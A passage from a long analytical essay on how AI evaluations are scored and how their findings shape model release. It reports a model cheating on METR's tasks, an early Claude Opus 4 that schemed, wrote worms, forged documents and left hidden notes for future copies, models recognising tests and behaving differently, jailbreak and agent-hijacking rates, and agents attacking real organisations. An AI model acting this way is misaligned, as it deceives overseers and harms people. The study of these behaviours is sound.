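| Official B | 100 | 20 | 16.7% | 10 | 18 | Release |

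The evaluator has helped both officials without judging how much a faster launch is worth. If every evaluation worked like this, Jeffrey would be right and evaluators could leave L1 and L2 to other people.

Leaving out the probability doesn't make the decision more neutral. Jeffrey discusses a rule from the statistician Abraham Wald for cases where nobody can justify a probability. In its simplest form, the rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Following it, both officials would hold the model, because a loss of 100 is worse than a loss of 5 or 20. They would also hold every later model for which disaster remained possible, however unlikely. Jeffrey considered this far too cautious as a general policy, though he thought it might suit some situations.

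The 10% estimate also depends on how the evaluator interprets ambiguous results. Suppose the model reached the goal by a trick in some of its runs, and the evaluator can't tell whether the trick shows real ability. The evaluator would put the probability of danger at 34% if it does and 2% if it doesn't. It gives the first reading a weight of one quarter, and a quarter of 34% plus three quarters of 2% makes 10%. With equal weights, the estimate would have been 18%, and both officials would have held the model. If the evaluator had ignored the tricks, the estimate would have been 2%, and both would have released it.

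Jeffrey could say that the weight is just another degree of belief, and sometimes it is. Other tests might show that such tricks rarely go with real ability, which would justify a low weight on purely factual grounds. But if the evidence fits any weight from an eighth to a half, the evaluator has to pick one by habit, convention or caution. The officials can't correct for that choice if they receive only the 10%.

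### Values before the probability

Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) answers Jeffrey mainly by pointing out that scientists risk errors when they choose a method, classify data and interpret results, all before anyone assigns a probability to the final claim. Decision-makers can't weigh errors that nobody has told them about, so the scientists have to do it. Douglas adds that people treat scientists' statements as authoritative, which makes it hard for scientists to disclaim responsibility for the foreseeable consequences of being wrong.

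Her main example is a study that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years and then looked for tumours. Three sets of experts have classified the same slides of the female rats' livers. According to the figures Douglas reproduces, Dow's team found tumours in 20 of the 50 rats given the middle dose. In a second reading, which the US Environmental Protection Agency commissioned in 1980, the count was 27. In 1990, seven pathologists working at the request of the paper industry counted 9. They had new standards for classifying the slides but still disagreed with one another, so they settled the matter by majority vote.

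The differences between the readings are not proof that the readers saw what their clients wanted. The 1990 team used revised categories, and all three readings found significantly more tumours at that dose than in the undosed rats. Readers who were strict about the dosed rats were also strict about the undosed ones, so subtracting the tumour rate in the undosed rats removes part of the difference. The increase is then about 30 percentage points in the first reading, 35 in the second and 16 in the third. The raw counts differ threefold and the increases a bit more than twofold, which is still a large gap for a regulator who has to set a limit.

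Douglas argues that a pathologist who calls every borderline slide harmless will raise few false alarms but miss some cancers, and regulators may then allow too much dioxin. Calling them all cancerous protects the public but may impose needless costs on industry. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would normally help, because they couldn't know which way an error would push the result, but it couldn't fully work here because the two higher doses visibly damaged the liver.

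She finds the same trade-off in the choice of method. With a stricter test of statistical significance, scientists report fewer false effects but miss more real ones. A bigger study reduces both errors, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost roughly $3 million. The trade-off also arises in interpretation, where scientists disagreed over whether dioxin has a safe dose. None of the readings showed a significant increase at the lowest dose, but with 50 rats per group the study could not have detected an extra cancer in one rat in a hundred. Countries that assumed a safe dose set limits about 100 times higher than those that did not, such as the US.

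In Douglas's view, researchers can use values to decide how much evidence is enough and which error to avoid, but wanting a claim to be true is never a reason to believe it. Values play no part in these decisions when the chance of error is negligible or when an error would affect nobody outside the research.

### Betz's defence of hedged reporting

Gregor Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, argues that scientists can hedge their findings instead of making these choices, so they don't have to decide which error is worse. In the dioxin case, they could report the range of tumour counts, analyse the data both with and without assuming a safe dose, and repeat the analysis at several levels of statistical significance. They could also state a finding conditionally ("if we accept this error rate, then ...") or say only that an outcome is possible. Betz argues that policymakers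 can use such hedged findings.

He also notices a gap in the claim that values are unavoidable. A scientist who faces two equally good readings could roll a die, and it isn't obvious which moral view she would be relying on. So he takes Douglas's version of the argument more seriously than Rudner's. Douglas can say that rolling a die would be irresponsible when people may get hurt.

Douglas objects that hedging doesn't remove the value judgement, because a statement of uncertainty may itself be wrong. Somebody has to judge it accurate enough, and that judgement again depends on how much an error would matter. Betz answers that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as "coal burns", which everyone takes for granted when making decisions. At the extreme, they can say they don't know what a policy would do. He points to the UN climate panel's guidance for its report authors,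 which sets out six states of knowledge. Authors should give a full probability distribution only in the best state, and in the poorest should say little more than that a process is badly understood.

His motive is democratic. If experts' values shape their findings, a handful of experts will partly determine society's goals in place of elected institutions. AISI and METR give a similar reason for leaving decisions to others.

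Betz is right that a cautious scientist can always find something safe to say, but it may not be useful. A forecast that tomorrow's temperature will be between −40 and 50 degrees carries almost no inductive risk, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to wear. Betz also assumes that scientists can vary their assumptions systematically. He concedes that they may lack the resources to find and state every uncertainty, but treats this as a practical obstacle that leaves the ideal untouched. For an evaluator with four working days, this obstacle is the main difficulty, because varying one assumption leaves less time to check another. The evaluator will sensibly spend that time checking for the errors that would do the most harm.

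### Scoring a model that cheats

GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating resembled a borderline slide. METR estimated the model's time horizon in three ways and trusted none of the results.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
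| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None published |

The lowest estimate puts GPT-5.6 about level with Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

Each method has a different flaw. When a model cheats, the attempt doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a failure assumes the model couldn't, which may understate its ability. Counting it as a success assumes the model could, or that cheating is just as good, and probably overstates its skill at long software projects. Discarding these attempts isn't neutral either, because it left METR without data for several of the long tasks that would have revealed the most about the upper end of the model's ability.

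How to score a stolen answer also depends on the purpose of the estimate. A company that wants to know how much programming it can hand over to a model should count it as a failure. Someone worried that a model might get around its restrictions has reason to see it as evidence of a dangerous skill, although a time horizon is a poor measure of that skill. METR's usual rule therefore suits the company better.

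METR had that rule before it tested the model, so it couldn't have chosen the rule to make this result look better or worse. This protects against bias, but it doesn't make the two errors equally harmful. Douglas would say that whoever adopted the rule should have considered the difference in harm.

METR published all three figures, which is close to what Betz recommends. But together the intervals run from 5 hours to 11,400, or from less than a working day to more than five working years, a range too wide for almost anyone to base a decision on. METR therefore relied instead on OpenAI's test scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

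METR accepted a hypothesis in Rudner's sense when it decided that indirect evidence was strong enough to deny that the model had reached a level at which mistakes could be very harmful. The decision may well have been correct. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI made the stronger claim that the model did not reach even the lower High threshold for self-improvement. If the model was that far below Critical, METR could have been much more cautious and still reached the same conclusion, so its view of how harmful an error would be hardly mattered. But METR's own measurements could not establish that the model was that far below Critical.

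### Compute budgets and success rates

Evaluators also have to decide when to stop a test. An AI agent works by producing tokens, and with more tokens it has more chances to explore, notice mistakes and start again. Most evaluators limit how many tokens it can use. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* warned that a fixed limit can systematically understate what agents can do, especially newer ones.

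AISI varied the token budget and measured how scores changed. In its set of narrow cyber tasks, agents solved about 8% only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some needed 50 million. For the leading models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated cyber time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit stops agents from finishing the tasks that would show a long horizon. But on a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

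The budget resembles the number of rats in Douglas's example, except that a low budget biases the result mainly towards understating ability. Extra testing costs money, and how much is worth spending depends on how bad it would be to miss a dangerous skill. In earlier work, AISI described the opposite mistake, paying for tokens that add nothing to the estimate. No statistical rule can determine how much public money should go towards avoiding either mistake.

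AISI's remedy is to report a curve of performance against compute, and to treat a score as a minimum if the curve is still rising when testing ends. This makes the headline result depend much less on the evaluator's judgement. A reader worried about petty criminals can look at the low-compute end of the curve, and one worried about hostile states can look at the high-compute end. Neither can see how the model would perform with more compute than AISI used. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether more compute has stopped extending what a model can do, which would at least give it a stated reason for ending a test.

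The headline time horizon also depends on which success rate the evaluator chooses. METR's headline horizons are for 50% success, while AISI's figures of 2 and 14 hours are for 80%. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task, and its odds of success halve whenever a task becomes twice as long. Its odds are then two to one on a four-hour task and four to one on a two-hour task, which is an 80% chance. The evaluator could therefore report a horizon of eight hours or two hours from the same runs. If the odds instead fell by a factor of four with each doubling, the 80% horizon would be four hours.

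The success rate that matters depends on the use, so neither 50% nor 80% is the correct one. A firm that wants to leave an agent unsupervised might reasonably demand more than 80%, while an attacker who can keep trying needs much less. With a one-in-five chance per attempt, ten independent attempts produce at least one success about 89% of the time. The choice of rate affects the measured level of capability more than the trend, at least on one early estimate. In November 2025 AISI found a doubling time of eight months at both 50% and 80% reliability, as quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

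Choosing a success rate is the easiest of the three problems for defenders of the value-free ideal, because it amounts to choosing a question, which they treat as a step that comes before science. The harm comes when readers mistake a result for one rate for a result for another, and an evaluator can prevent most of that by publishing both. Publishing more figures won't solve the cheating problem, because they wouldn't show what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. METR notes that its prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so it might learn more from new runs with different instructions than from rescoring the old ones.

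### The 1983 separation of assessment from management

American regulators faced a similar problem with chemicals. In 1983 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. The report distinguished risk assessment, which estimates how much harm a substance is likely to do, from risk management, in which officials weigh that estimate against costs, law and politics to decide what to do. An assessor establishes whether the substance can cause harm, how the harm rises with the dose and how much of the substance people encounter, and then describes the overall risk.

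The council recognised that assessors constantly have to choose between plausible assumptions when the evidence runs out, so it did not claim that assessment was pure science. It called these choices "risk assessment policy" and wanted agencies to adopt guidelines for them in advance. Its proposal sounds like Jeffrey's division of labour turned into procedure, and people often remember it that way, but the council accepted that assessors would make such choices. It wanted a clear distinction between the two kinds of work and did not recommend moving the assessors into a separate organisation.

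Later reports from the council kept the distinction but loosened it. *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) urged the Environmental Protection Agency to explain its default assumptions and say when it would depart from them. *Understanding Risk* (1996) recommended that affected people help frame the analysis from the start, and *Science and Decisions* (2009) advised assessors to begin with the choices officials faced.

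Critics think the original line encouraged people to pretend that risk assessment is value-free. In her dissertation, *The Use of Science in Policy-Making*, Douglas concluded that it can't claim to be, and that the regulatory process has to change to allow for this. *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023) accuses scientists and policymakers of acting as if only risk managers needed to think about consequences. It adds that reasonable experts nearly always disagree about methods, so a party with money and connections can find a qualified one to argue for the answer it prefers. The three readings of the rat livers show how much choice such a party can have. These criticisms are fair to the popular version of the 1983 report but less damaging to its proposal for guidelines, which makes some of the value judgements public before anyone knows whom they will favour.

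AI evaluation separates measuring risk from deciding what to do about it, but evaluators have little outside guidance on how to measure. AISI leaves release decisions to developers, as a risk assessor would leave them to a regulator. But METR decided for itself how to score cheating, and AISI is working out for itself how much compute is enough. They probably know more about these questions than any official does. Still, if a scoring rule makes one kind of error more likely, the people who will bear the consequences of that error have some claim to a say in choosing the rule.

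### How much can hedging achieve?

Most philosophers who specialise in the subject now reject the value-free ideal, though Matthew Brown, one of them, notes that some do not. The two sides disagree less about practice. *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?* (Carrier 2021) proposes that advisers state value judgements as separate premises, without endorsing them, and offer several policy packages for different social goals. An evaluator could do this for the two officials with two sentences, one for readers who think a delay would matter little and one for those who think it would matter a lot.

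Ranges, stated assumptions and several scoring rules work best when somebody can recalculate the result. If an official knows that the 10% is a weighted average of 34% and 2%, with weights of a quarter and three quarters, she can substitute her own weights. If she has a curve of performance against compute, she can pick the compute budget of the attacker she is worried about. In these cases the evaluator has handed over to her the judgement that Rudner thought it couldn't avoid making.

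Hedging doesn't work for runs nobody paid for, tasks nobody included, or an assumption the whole field shares and so never states. It also fails when an honest range is too wide to use and the evaluator, like METR, adds a conclusion because readers need one.

Rudner wanted scientists to stay objective and to be precise about the value judgements in their work. To meet that standard, METR would also have had to state how likely it thought it was to be wrong about the Critical threshold, and how much doubt it would have tolerated before refusing to give a view. The first is a probability, which even Jeffrey would have wanted. The second is a value judgement, which readers can dispute only if METR publishes it.

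## How does a finding come to shape release and access?

An evaluator's finding can influence a release in several ways. The developer may apply its own safety framework to the result, take the evaluator's advice, or fix an argument that the evaluator has criticised. Customers and insurers may choose between models based on test results, and press coverage of a result may embarrass the developer. The *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), from the British government's AI Security Institute, says that the institute's work helps companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions", but gives no example of a decision that the work changed.

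Such examples are hard to find, because outsiders rarely know what a developer had planned before a finding.

### Thresholds in a safety framework

A finding affects release and access most directly through a capability threshold in a safety framework, because the developer has committed to a response before it sees the result. In principle, it doesn't matter who ran the test. An outsider's result should matter most when the developer's own result is close to the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the example of a model that falls just short of a threshold for autonomous AI research, where having somebody else repeat the tests would help.

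Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 illustrates how a threshold works. The company's policy at the time sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 added stronger protection against theft and misuse, particularly involving biological weapons. Before the launch, Anthropic tested many versions of each model and compiled the highest scores any version reached. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), several outside red-teamers also reported that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards and the weaker Sonnet 4 with ASL-2.

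Anthropic launched Sonnet 4 on the same day and under the same policy as Opus 4, and gave it lighter safeguards because it scored lower. The comparison is rough, but the testing as a whole almost certainly changed the conditions on which Anthropic released Opus 4. It is impossible to tell from the public record how much the outside evaluators contributed, because Anthropic combined their reports with its own results, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision.

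On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. It had previously committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards for the next level in place in time. That commitment had always had exceptions, although Semafor described it as a binary trigger. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

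Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, keeps a commitment to delay in only two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, provisionally defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic will delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk and it cannot yet match them. It promises some safeguards regardless of what competitors do, including at least ASL-3 protection against chemical and biological misuse. It also promises to publish safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free, but not obliged, to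 pause whenever it sees fit.

Anthropic's main justification is that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. Williams and Freund report a second justification that matters more for evaluators. Reaching a threshold would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached it. The more burdensome a finding's consequences are for the developer, the stronger the developer's motive to dispute the finding or to choose a test that can't quite establish it.

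The events of that February show how much room there was for judgement. On 10 February Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The company admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later version 3.0 replaced that threshold with the much higher one about doubling the pace of progress. There is no evidence that Anthropic changed the threshold because Opus 4.6 was close to it. Chris Painter, then METR's policy director, had reviewed an early draft of version 3.0. He told TIME that the change reflected a shift into "triage mode" because methods of assessing risk were not keeping up with capabilities, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026).

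The change affected what an outside finding could do. If an evaluator had proved in March 2026 that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, the old policy would have required Anthropic to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Under the new policy, the proof would have been one more piece of evidence for the next Risk Report. The practical loss was smaller than this suggests, because Anthropic had already volunteered a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Williams and Freund reasonably prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would probably have broken. But evaluators lost a rule that could, at least on paper, have stopped development because of a result, without their having to persuade anyone.

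In the same document, Anthropic says it would probably be best, across the industry, for third parties to determine which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. For Anthropic's own models, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research, under contract to Anthropic, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. It found that this version engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. In some runs the model tried to write self-propagating worms, fabricated legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, and it did not believe the model could cause a catastrophe. It still advised Anthropic not to deploy this version "either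 internally or externally", because the model schemed so often when deception was useful. Leicht wants evaluators to make plain recommendations like this one.

Anthropic released a later version and wrote that Apollo's findings largely matched what it had already seen. It attributed most of the behaviour to a fault in the early version, which readily obeyed harmful system prompts (instructions a business customer can set before a conversation starts). Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only training dataset containing such prompts. It thought this was only part of the cause and made several changes to the training. It also objected that most of Apollo's scenarios told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost" and that none used a typical prompt for a helpful and honest assistant. Even so, it called the increase in scheming since Claude Sonnet 3.7 highly concerning.

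Anthropic did what Apollo had recommended, but this is weak evidence that Apollo caused it. Anthropic had found the problem independently, and it tests many early versions that it never intends to sell. Apollo's report may have made the repair more urgent or persuaded somebody who had doubted the internal results, but Anthropic mentions no such effect in the system card.

A second test by Apollo would have shown whether the fix worked in the scenarios that had prompted the advice, but Anthropic had no results from those evaluations for the final model. It used similar scenarios of its own to judge that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. That judgment may have been right, but Anthropic wanted to launch the model and also decided for itself that it had met the objection.

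### Reviews of a developer's reasoning

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI asked METR to review its safety experiments. OpenAI can't recall such a model, so it first tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. It used malicious fine-tuning, which is extra training meant to stop the model refusing and to raise its skill in biology and hacking. If the retrained model stayed below the High threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an ordinary attacker presumably wouldn't get it past that threshold either.

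METR (2025) reviewed this method on OpenAI's terms. Its recommendations could cover only additional tests or ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, and OpenAI had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days. An earlier version of the guidelines had also allowed suggestions about safeguards. METR did not evaluate whether releasing the model was a good idea. It made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

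| Urgent recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Run more checks on ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols | It fixed problems that had inflated scores and retested all the models |
| Train the model on material more like ProtocolQA | It added artificial protocols into which its o3 model had inserted errors |
| Show how biology and cyber scores change with more computing power at test time | It did so for one test |
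| State what computing power, expertise and data a poorly resourced attacker would have | It defined this in its paper |
| Separate failures caused by refusals from failures caused by lack of ability | It published results for a version trained only not to refuse |
| Give clear criteria for rating a model High | It published none, and said it made a holistic judgement |

METR counted the first five as implemented and the last as partly addressed. OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17. METR's table lists eight, so OpenAI may have also counted the partly addressed one.

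Two of the urgent items concerned ProtocolQA because the earlier model o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests. If OpenAI treated those baselines as its threshold, ProtocolQA might have been the only test keeping a model below High. METR couldn't tell whether OpenAI did this. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not reveal them or its reasoning.

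METR's influence on OpenAI's experiments is well documented, because METR made specific requests and OpenAI answered them, but its influence on the release is not. OpenAI concluded that the model did not reach High and published it on 5 August 2025, the date of its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Without the threshold, nobody outside the company can tell how close the model came to it, or whether METR's changes moved the model closer. Comparing drafts gives some of the best evidence of what a review changed. METR had originally described how the treatment of thresholds differed between an early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version, but OpenAI asked it to delete the comparison because drafts are confidential.

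METR's review of Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February 2026, shows a different limit. Anthropic argued, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious weaknesses in that survey. The most important question asked whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the surrounding tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%.

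Anthropic also told employees in the survey that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out. Five of the 16 first gave an answer that implied a higher risk. Anthropic followed up only with these five, so the follow-up could move the result only toward lower risk. It reported that they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it received only summaries of the exchanges.

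METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It was persuaded partly by its own testing and partly by the fact that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. This record of public use could not have justified releasing the model, because it did not exist until after the release. METR (2026) had reasoned similarly in March when it reviewed Anthropic's separate report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, noting that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

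Neither review could have affected the launch. METR began the second one on 6 March and published it on 8 May, when Opus 4.6 had been on sale for about three months. Anthropic's policy allows reviews to come after a launch. Under the policy, Anthropic schedules Risk Reports by date rather than by launch, asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, and requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and is heavily redacted. In April Anthropic also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request a review. Zvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report, but METR reviewed two sections of it anyway, according to METR's list of publications.

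The February review did affect what Anthropic planned to write. Anthropic had reported that none of the 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold, although one had never directly answered the main question. It had also left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements to the tools. METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed Anthropic would correct both points, and it recommended the first to readers. Anthropic planned the corrections in response to specific criticisms, so the causal link is fairly clear. But the corrections were small, and METR's objection that the survey could not support the conclusion remained in both versions.

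### Buyers and insurers

Customers can act on a finding without the developer's agreement. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation which found that three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek performed worse than four American models and were much easier to misuse. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreaking technique was used, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task.

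The models had been available for download for months, so the evaluation could only affect who went on using them. Many public buyers had already decided. Texas and Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, and Reuters reported in March that bureaus of the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, had done the same. CAISI's results cannot have caused these decisions, which came at least six months earlier and were mostly about where DeepSeek sends users' data and the Chinese government's power over it. The results may have discouraged private companies, but this is hard to tell because a company that stops using a free model has no reason to announce it.

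Buyers also had reason to question the comparison's purpose. The Trump administration had told CAISI in its AI Action Plan to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof of American dominance and of the danger of relying on foreign AI. The 94% figure could still be right, and anyone with enough computing power can check it because the models are open. But a customer choosing between suppliers might reasonably want a test from someone who isn't promoting one of them.

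An insurance rule would put more pressure on a supplier, because failing a test would cost it money. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, offers something close to this. In 2025 it introduced AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and it sells insurance tied to audits and technical tests against that standard. The rule applies mainly to companies that build products on top of models, not to the models' developers. A company that fails can also go uninsured or look for another insurer, so the test does not yet have the force of the imaginary "top five" clause, which would shut a developer out of the banks.

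### Publicity

A finding can also put pressure on a developer by embarrassing it. Within days of the launch, Fortune (2025) reported Apollo's advice against the early version of Claude Opus 4. Readers learned of this advice only because Anthropic had included it in the system card. The same article noted that critics had recently attacked Google and OpenAI for publishing model cards late or not at all. A developer that discloses a damning finding gets worse publicity than one that discloses nothing and is criticized only for its lack of transparency. Unless customers or governments punish silence more heavily, publicity gives developers a reason to disclose less.

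News coverage after a launch can't change that launch, though fear of it might change the next one. Anthropic's policy relies on this to some extent. It says the company wants outside reviewers' judgements to "carry significant weight in the eyes of the public as well as our employees". Employees may matter more than the public, since a developer can't easily replace many of its researchers if they lose confidence in its safety work.

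Evaluators' findings do not seem to have been the main cause of the training pauses of August and September 2026, the most visible case of developers slowing down under public scrutiny. According to Fortune (2026), some people in the industry credited an open letter asking for a way to slow frontier AI if needed, signed by Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, among others. The companies had also just discovered that their own agents had attacked real organisations, which would be reason enough to stop. Anthropic announced METR's outside review of its incidents along with its pause, so the review's conclusions could not have led to the pause.

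### Reactivity and models that recognise tests

People respond to findings, but they also change their behaviour because they expect to be measured. Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder called this reactivity in *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), a study of how American law schools responded to the annual rankings in *U.S. News & World Report*. The magazine had no authority over the schools, but applicants used its rankings to choose where to study, and deans came to manage their schools with the ranking formula in mind.

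Espeland and Sauder described two ways that rankings change law schools. The first is a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a school's rank affects its reputation and applicants, which then affect its next rank, so a difference that began as noise can become real. The second is commensuration, which puts different qualities on a single scale. It makes a school that trains public defenders well look like a worse version of a school that places its graduates in large firms. Some schools shifted money towards whatever the formula rewarded. Others gamed the formula, for example by moving students with low test scores into part-time programmes that it did not count.

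*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) argues that AI evaluation has the same weakness in a more severe form. The paper draws a comparison with Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and cut emissions only during the test. An AI developer could do something similar on purpose, and a model might also come to behave differently under test without anyone intending it.

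AI models adapt to evaluations through training. Test questions leak into the training data, as OpenAI disclosed for GPT-4, or the developer trains the next version on tasks that resemble the test. Gasser and colleagues are right that neither requires a plan to cheat, but they overstate how directly models adapt when they write that models absorb the lessons of an evaluation while it is still going on. A model's weights normally stay fixed during a test, and a bad score does not change them. In the gpt-oss case, however, METR wanted OpenAI to train the model on material like ProtocolQA. Such training makes sense when the aim is to find the worst an attacker could achieve, but it misleads when the aim is to find out how the model will normally behave.

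A model can also react within a single test if it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic ran an automated classifier over 414 transcripts of simulated conversations with Claude Opus 4 and found five in which the model seemed to remark that the situation was artificial. In the same simulated settings, it found 18 for Claude Sonnet 4 and seven for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. These figures are probably minimums, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models directly whether a transcript came from a test or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

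Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In May 2025, Anthropic did not yet have the data to say whether it does. Later that year, Apollo and OpenAI reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that being aware of evaluation led models to take fewer covert actions than when they were unaware. A model may still misjudge what a test is for, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did when it tried to guess what Apollo was measuring, but a model that behaves well in general will pass many safety tests without guessing correctly.

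If a model schemes during a test it recognises, the finding is still valid and may even understate the problem, but if it behaves well, the evaluator can't be sure it would do so in real use. Evaluators who rely on such tests will therefore tend to reassure developers too often. METR's use of evidence from public deployment is a sensible response, but that evidence comes after the release decision. Gasser and colleagues cite a federal report from March 2026 which found that methods for monitoring AI after release remain underdeveloped.

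### Influence without a gate

Evaluators almost inevitably have some influence on developers, because developers change their behavior when they expect to be measured (reactivity). A developer that expects METR to read its next Risk Report has a reason to count its survey answers properly. One that expects Apollo to test its model has a reason to train against scheming, or at least against scheming in scenarios like Apollo's. An evaluator that gives no advice still has this influence, because developers can infer from its choice of tests what others will notice.

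The public record does not show that an outside finding changed whether or when a developer released a model in any of these cases. The clearest effects of outside findings were on OpenAI's experiments and on the wording of Anthropic's report. Capability results did change the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, but Anthropic based that decision on both internal and outside evidence.

The developers could also, in practice, ignore what they did not like. OpenAI twice declined to give METR its criteria for a High rating and suffered no visible consequence. Anthropic could launch Opus 4 without asking Apollo to test it again. Both companies also had ample opportunity to contest the findings. OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its Risk Report but did not, and it published Apollo's advice next to its own reply. DeepSeek had no comparable chance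 to answer CAISI before publication, but the evaluation did not stop anyone from downloading DeepSeek's models.

By the three tests, these evaluators had influence but were not gatekeepers. They could become gatekeepers without improving their methods. If Anthropic had kept a firm commitment to pause at a threshold and had accepted outside results as proof that a model had crossed it, the same finding would have been very hard to ignore. A government could have a similar effect by telling a developer that it expects to see test results before a launch, as the US government did in 2026.

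## Did US government testing become a licence in practice in 2026?

In May 2026 the US government tested AI models only by agreement with their developers. By early July it had forced Anthropic to withdraw a model from sale, and OpenAI had restricted the launch of another at the government's request. Both happened within weeks of an executive order that explicitly created no licence for AI models.

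### The path to the executive order

The first restriction of the year came from a developer, Anthropic, which considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for the public when it announced the model in April. Through Project Glasswing, it let only a few dozen cybersecurity vendors, large technology companies and the US government try the model, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*. No official had to approve the list. Developers decided who could use their most powerful models until that summer, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

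Mythos Preview, which completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network, also changed minds in Washington. The Trump administration had revoked President Biden's AI order on its first day and resisted most regulation since. It reconsidered once models could find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*.

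Early in May, news outlets reported that the administration was considering a mandatory review of models before release. The next day Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, access to their unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated agreements dating from 2024, so every major American developer now took part voluntarily. Tom's Hardware reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then (*Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*).

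Later that month Trump abandoned a draft order that would have given the government 90 days of access to a new model. The version he signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, allows up to 30 days (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, 2026).

### What the order provides

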